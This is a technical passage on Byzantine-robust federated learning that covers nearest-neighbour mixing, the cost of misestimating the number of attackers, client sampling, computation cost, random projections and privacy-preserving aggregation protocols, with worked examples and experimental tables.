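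Under ALIE, the new rule's advantage over the median alone depends on the dataset. On MNIST with seven attackers, the two were about equal, with the new rule at 91.54% and the median at 91.94%. On CIFAR-10 with four attackers, the new rule reached 69.10% and the median 57.79%. Wang and colleagues did not test NNM under ALIE or their own rule under STRIKE, so their experiments do not establish whether the new rule withstands the attacks that most clearly defeat the combination.

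## What the server must know, compute and see

Most of the guarantees and tests so far assume that the server knows how many clients are Byzantine, but a real server has to guess this number, f̂. Nearest-neighbour mixing uses the guess to set the size of each neighbour set, n − f̂, while the coordinate-wise median does not use it.

### Assuming too few attackers

If f̂ is smaller than f, each neighbour set has more members than there are honest clients, so it includes at least f − f̂ attackers, however extreme their updates are.

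Suppose three honest clients send 0, 1 and 4, and two attackers both send a large number M, but the server assumes only one attacker.

| Update | Its four nearest values | Mixed update |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 and 4 | 0, 1, 4, M | (M + 5)/4 |
| M (both attackers) | 1, 4, M, M | (2M + 5)/4 |

The median of the five mixed updates is (M + 5)/4, which is 251.25 for M = 1,000 and grows without limit as M increases. Without mixing, the median is 4 for any M above 4. With the correct f̂ = 2, mixing followed by the median returns 5/3, the honest mean.

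Using a different rule after mixing cannot fix this. The three honest clients' mixed updates are equal, and a rule that tolerates two attackers must return the shared value whenever three of its five inputs are equal. If all the honest clients send 0, the output is (f − f̂)M/(n − f̂), so the attackers can set it to any value by choosing M, as they can with plain averaging.

Chen, Zhang and Huang proved in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* that the trimmed mean fails in the same way when f̂ is too small. They also constructed a training task on which the model diverges in this case at any constant learning rate, even though every honest client has the same loss.

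A low guess slightly reduces the harm from ALIE. Mixing then leaves out fewer honest updates while keeping the attackers' updates, and the shift calculated in the previous section becomes about ηf/(n − f̂) standard deviations. But attackers facing a low guess would choose a large M instead.

### Assuming too many attackers

Overestimating f does limited harm. In the earlier five-client example, the honest clients send 0, 1, 4 and 7 and the attacker sends 100. With f̂ = 1, the output is the honest mean, 3. With f̂ = 2, each neighbour set has three members, so the mixed updates are 1.67, 1.67, 4, 4 and 37, and the output is their median, 4.

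Some of this cost is unavoidable. Chen and colleagues proved that if a rule tolerates f̂ attackers when there are only f, its κ is at least

f̂/(n − f − f̂)

The argument is the same as for the floor when f is known. The rule has to ignore any f̂ clients whenever all the others agree, even if those f̂ clients are honest, as they all are when f is zero.

They also extended the composition theorem to cases where f̂ exceeds f, with the factor 12f̂/(n − f) mentioned earlier. Combining the extended theorem with the median's exact κ* gives κ′ ≤ 24f̂/(n + 1 − 2f) for an odd number of clients, which is always less than 24 times the floor. The next table uses 17 clients, one of them Byzantine. Its lower limits for mixing come from an example in which f̂ honest clients send 1, the attacker sends −0.999 and everyone else sends 0.

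| Assumed f̂ | Floor for any rule that tolerates f̂ attackers | Median alone, exact κ* | Mixing, then median: κ′ is at least | Mixing, then median: κ′ is at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 6.0 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.5 | 12 |

The last row shows why the median is weak against a single attacker. To protect against every possible minority of attackers, a server has to set f̂ = (n − 1)/2. The floor is then (n − 1)/(n + 1 − 2f), which equals the median's κ*. No rule with such broad protection can have a smaller worst-case error, so the median's large κ* is unavoidable for a rule that needs no estimate of f. Mixing can beat the median only if the server assumes that the number of attackers is not large.

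The same floor applies to training. For any rule that tolerates f̂ attackers, Chen and colleagues constructed losses for which the average squared gradient stays at or above f̂G²/(n − f − f̂), unless the model never moves. With 17 honest clients and f̂ = 4, the floor is 0.31G² even without an attack.

They tested the trade-off on CIFAR-10 with 16 clients, using the trimmed mean rather than mixing or the median. The attackers sent random noise. The table gives accuracy in percent.

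| Assumed f̂ | No attackers, α = 0.1 | No attackers, α = 10 | Four attackers, α = 0.1 | Four attackers, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.61 | 80.24 | 10.01 | 10.01 |
| 3 | 51.87 | 78.28 | 11.46 | 25.70 |
| 4 | 48.47 | 77.93 | 54.58 | 75.80 |
| 7 | 43.38 | 77.87 | 43.69 | 74.02 |

Missing one attacker out of four was enough to ruin training, even when the attack was unsophisticated noise. Overestimating the number of attackers barely reduced performance when clients had similar data, but reduced it by up to 22 points when their data differed. A server that is unsure of the number should therefore guess high, although this will do the most harm on heterogeneous data, which mixing was designed to handle. How much overestimating hurts mixing itself is unknown, because a client that the trimmed mean would cut can still contribute to some neighbour averages.

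### When the server contacts only some clients

A server with thousands of clients usually contacts a random sample in each round. The attackers' share of the sample varies between rounds, so the server can't know it in advance even if it knows their exact share of all clients.

Suppose 15 of 150 clients are Byzantine and the server samples five. On average, the sample contains half an attacker. The probability that it contains at least three, and so a malicious majority, is

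[C(15,3)·C(135,2) + C(15,4)·C(135,1) + C(15,5)] / C(150,5) ≈ 0.0073

where C(a,b) is the number of ways to choose b clients from a. This looks negligible, but over 500 rounds the probability of at least one such round is about 97%. One is enough, because a malicious majority can move the model anywhere.

Sampling more clients per round makes an attacker majority unlikely, but f̂ still has to be well above the average number of attackers. With 26 clients per round, that average is 2.6. If the server rounds this up and sets f̂ to 3, the true number is higher in about a quarter of rounds.

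In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Allouah and colleagues derived a condition for choosing both numbers. For a sample of m clients, the probability that no round out of T contains more than f̂ attackers is at least p if

m ≥ ln(T/(1 − p)) / D(f̂/m, f/n)

where D(a, b) = a·ln(a/b) + (1 − a)·ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) measures how surprising a share a would be if the true share were b. The condition also requires f̂/m to lie between f/n and 1/2. For 15 attackers among 150 clients, 500 rounds and p = 0.99, they arrived at a sample of 26. They set f̂ to 11, although the condition strictly requires 12. Both are cautious: an exact count shows that f̂ = 9 already keeps the probability of failure below 1% for the whole run.

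Setting f̂ this cautiously raises the floor on κ. With f̂ = 11, the floor is 11/12, or about 0.92, even in a typical round with three attackers in the sample. If the server contacted all 150 clients and assumed 15 attackers, the floor would be 0.125.

The number of clients the server must sample each round depends on the fraction that are Byzantine and very little on the total number of clients. If 20% are Byzantine, sampling 57 clients per round is enough for a guarantee over 500 rounds, whether the federation has a thousand clients or a million. With 186, the error is of the same order as if the server sampled every client, so larger samples add little protection.

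Allouah and colleagues tested this on FEMNIST with 30 attackers among 150 clients, using mixing followed by the trimmed mean. Training failed when the server sampled fewer than 30 clients, about half the number the formula requires. However, their simulation set every model parameter to zero whenever a sample contained more than f̂ attackers. The experiment therefore confirms the sampling calculation but doesn't show what an actual attack would do to the mixed updates.

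Sampling also weakens client momentum. A phone that takes part once a month has no recent gradients to average, and its old ones were computed on a very different model. The batch noise then leaves a permanent error, though more local steps can reduce it. Allouah and colleagues left open whether a better method could remove it.

Another approach limits how far attackers can move the model in a round where they have a majority. The method in *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (Malinovskii, 2026) does this by clipping the differences between successive gradients. Allouah and colleagues objected to the 2023 version of this method because it relies on occasional rounds in which every client participates, and its error bound grows as those rounds become rarer.

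### The cost of comparing every pair

In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues put the computing cost of mixing at order dn², compared with dn for the median. Take 100 clients, 10 of them Byzantine, and a model with a million parameters:

- There are 4,950 pairs of updates. Each distance takes about three million operations (a subtraction, a squaring and an addition per parameter), so the distances take about 15 billion.
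- Each of the 100 mixed updates is the sum of 90 vectors, which takes another 9 billion.
- The median has to find the middle of 100 values for each parameter, which takes a few hundred million comparisons.

Mixing thus multiplies the server's work by about 80. It would be unsafe to speed up the second step by adding up all 100 updates once and then subtracting the 10 that each client drops, although this would take only about a billion operations. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 10³⁰ + 1 − 10³⁰ equals 0, so an attacker that sends enormous values could erase the honest ones through rounding, even though every honest client drops the attacker's update.

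A processor that performs ten trillion operations per second can do 24 billion in a few milliseconds. With 1,000 clients and a billion parameters, it would need about four minutes per round. Memory also becomes a problem because the server has to keep every update, which takes four terabytes in this larger example. The server can compute medians one parameter at a time, but it needs the distances over all parameters before it can form the first average.

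Allouah and colleagues argue that this much computation is acceptable because Krum also compares every pair of updates, and because the computation grows only linearly with d. Sampling clients also reduces the number of comparisons, since 26 clients form 325 pairs, while 150 form 11,175.

### Approximate distances

Allouah and colleagues suggest approximate nearest-neighbour search to save time, but they do not prove that their guarantee still holds with it. The guarantee does hold if the errors in the distances are bounded.

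Suppose each squared distance that the server uses is within a factor of 1 ± ε of the true one. An attacker's update that displaces an honest one then has a true squared distance of at most (1 + ε)/(1 − ε) times that of the honest update. In step 1 of the composition proof, the displaced and displacing updates together contributed a factor of 2. That factor becomes 1 + (1 + ε)/(1 − ε), which equals 2/(1 − ε), and the rest of the proof is unchanged:

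κ′ ≤ (8f/((1 − ε)(n − f))) · (κ + 1)

An ε of 0.5 doubles the bound. A search method that usually finds the right neighbours but occasionally returns a distant one has no such guarantee, because a single distant malicious update can pull an average far off.

Random projection can provide the bounded errors. The server multiplies each update by a random matrix, which reduces its d numbers to a much smaller number k while roughly preserving the distances between updates. In *Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning*, Zuo, Li and colleagues (2026) applied this to rules that weight whole updates by their distances, such as Krum and the geometric median. They proved that, with high probability, projection raises the error due to attackers by a factor of at most (1 + ε)/(1 − ε). They exclude the coordinate-wise median because projection combines the individual parameters. The server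 can still use projection here if it chooses neighbours from the projected updates, then averages the original ones and takes the median of those averages.

Random projection saves less computation than it first appears to. For 100 clients, ε = 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, Zuo and colleagues' condition requires k to be about 8,000. Computing the distances then takes only about 120 million operations, but multiplying the updates by a dense random matrix takes 800 billion, far more than computing the exact distances. The matrix therefore has to be sparse or specially structured. *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* (Shestakov, Aletov and Beznosikov, 2026) lists structured projections that take on the order of d·log d operations per update, or about 2 billion for all 100 clients. Forming the mixed updates still takes 9 billion, so the total falls from about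 24 billion to 11 billion.

The attackers must also not know the projection matrix when they choose their updates. Suppose a model has two parameters and the projection keeps only their sum. An attacker that sends (M, −M) then appears at distance zero from an honest client that sends (0, 0). It enters the neighbour set however large M is, and the output can again grow without limit. *Screen Before You Fetch* (2025), which applies projections in networks without a server, cites a proof by Hardt and Woodruff that no linear projection preserves lengths when someone can adapt the inputs to it.

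A server that receives full updates can avoid this by drawing a new matrix after they arrive. If clients send only their projections to save bandwidth, they need the matrix beforehand, so the server cannot wait to draw it. Shestakov and colleagues save bandwidth this way and allow attackers to see the matrix, but their server compares each message with its own trusted gradient, which the threat model here excludes.

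### The conflict with privacy

A client's update can reveal much about the client's data, so secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server. In a common version, each pair of clients agrees on a random vector, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Each masked update looks random, but the random vectors cancel in the sum, which is all the server needs for plain averaging.

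Nearest-neighbour mixing needs the distance between every two updates, and the coordinate-wise median needs the order of the clients' values for every parameter. Neither can be computed from the sum of the updates, which is all that standard secure aggregation shows the server. Because secure aggregation masks each update, an attacker could also use it to hide a malicious one.

One solution, from *Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning* (2020), uses a second server. Each client splits its update into two random-looking parts and sends one to each server. The servers jointly compute the pairwise distances, and one of them applies a distance-based rule. The rule gives the same result as it would without the privacy protection, but the servers could recover every update by pooling their parts.

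In *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, Egger and Bitar present a single-server mixing protocol based on secret sharing. To share the number 5, for example, a client picks a random number, say 3, and forms the line 5 + 3x. It gives the value 8 (at x = 1) to one client and 11 (at x = 2) to another. Neither value alone reveals the 5, but together they determine the line and therefore the 5. In practice, the arithmetic is modulo a large number, and polynomials of degree z protect the secret from z clients who pool their shares.

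The protocol has eight steps:

1. Each client splits its gradient into shares and sends one to every other client. A verification procedure detects inconsistent shares.
2. For every pair of gradients, each client subtracts its two shares and computes the squared length of the difference. The result is a share of the squared distance, which the client randomises and sends to the server.
3. The server reconstructs all the distances and finds each client's n − f nearest neighbours.
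4. The clients add a common random mask, which the server does not know, to their gradient shares.
5. The server retrieves the masked sum of each neighbour set. It uses private information retrieval, a way to fetch data without revealing which data, so the clients do not learn who is whose neighbour.
6. The server splits each masked sum into new shares and sends them to the clients.
7. The clients remove the mask, which leaves them with shares of the mixed updates.
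8. The clients and the server compute the distances between mixed updates as in step 2. The server uses them to run Krum or Multi-Krum, and the clients send only the shares it needs to reconstruct the result.

The server never sees an individual gradient or an unmasked neighbour sum, apart from the final result. Unlike most cryptography, this protection does not rely on a mathematical problem being hard to solve, so more computing power would not break it.

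### What the private version gives up

The protocol needs more honest clients than mixing alone. Squaring the shares in step 2 doubles the degree of the polynomial, and the server needs extra shares to correct false ones. Because of this and the verification step, n must be greater than both 3f and 2(z + f). With 17 clients, the protocol tolerates at most five attackers, compared with eight for mixing without privacy. If four of the 17 are attackers, it protects against at most four clients who pool their shares. It also assumes that no client colludes with the server and that the clients have a source of shared randomness, which a trusted generator could provide once at the start.

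The server still learns the distance between every pair of updates, which determines their relative positions up to rotation, reflection and shift. It can therefore see which clients have similar data and that the Welsh speaker's data is unusual, though not in what way.

The protocol also cannot compute the coordinate-wise median, which depends on order, not distance. On MNIST, using Krum instead of the median after mixing lowered average accuracy under attack by only two points.

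Communication is the largest overhead. With n clients and a model of d parameters, each client sends on the order of dn² numbers per round, compared with d without privacy protection and dn in BREA, an earlier private scheme that uses Multi-Krum without mixing. For 40 clients, dn² is roughly 1,600 times the size of the model, ignoring constant factors.

Egger and Bitar make this practical by reducing d itself. Instead of computing a gradient, each client moves the model slightly forwards and backwards along R random directions that all clients share, measures how much the loss changes along each, and reports only those R numbers. This resembles the random projections above, but the attackers can safely know the directions because the server moves the model only along them, so an attacker can't hide a large component in any other direction.

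The method was tested with a linear classifier on MNIST, with 40 clients, 10 of them Byzantine, and α = 0.1. The table gives the highest accuracy during training, in percent. The last column gives results for the version that uses 64 numbers per client in place of a gradient with 7,840 entries.

| Attack | Multi-Krum | NNM, then Multi-Krum | NNM, then Multi-Krum, with 64 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
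| ALIE | 86.1 | 86.9 | 89.2 |
| Fall of Empires | 45.5 | 60.0 | 54.9 |
| Sign flipping | 52.8 | 61.1 | 60.8 |
| Label flipping | 87.1 | 89.3 | 90.0 |

The compressed version did about as well as full gradients, and mixing helped most under the two attacks that did the most damage.

The compression matters far more for large models. Egger and Bitar fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, to classify the sentiment of sentences. Three of the 15 clients carried out ALIE. They compressed each client's update to five numbers per round, a 71-million-fold reduction. The private versions were about as accurate as mixing followed by the trimmed mean without privacy, though training took 20,000 rounds. In such fine-tuning tasks, adding mixing to Multi-Krum helped less than when they trained the digit classifier from scratch.
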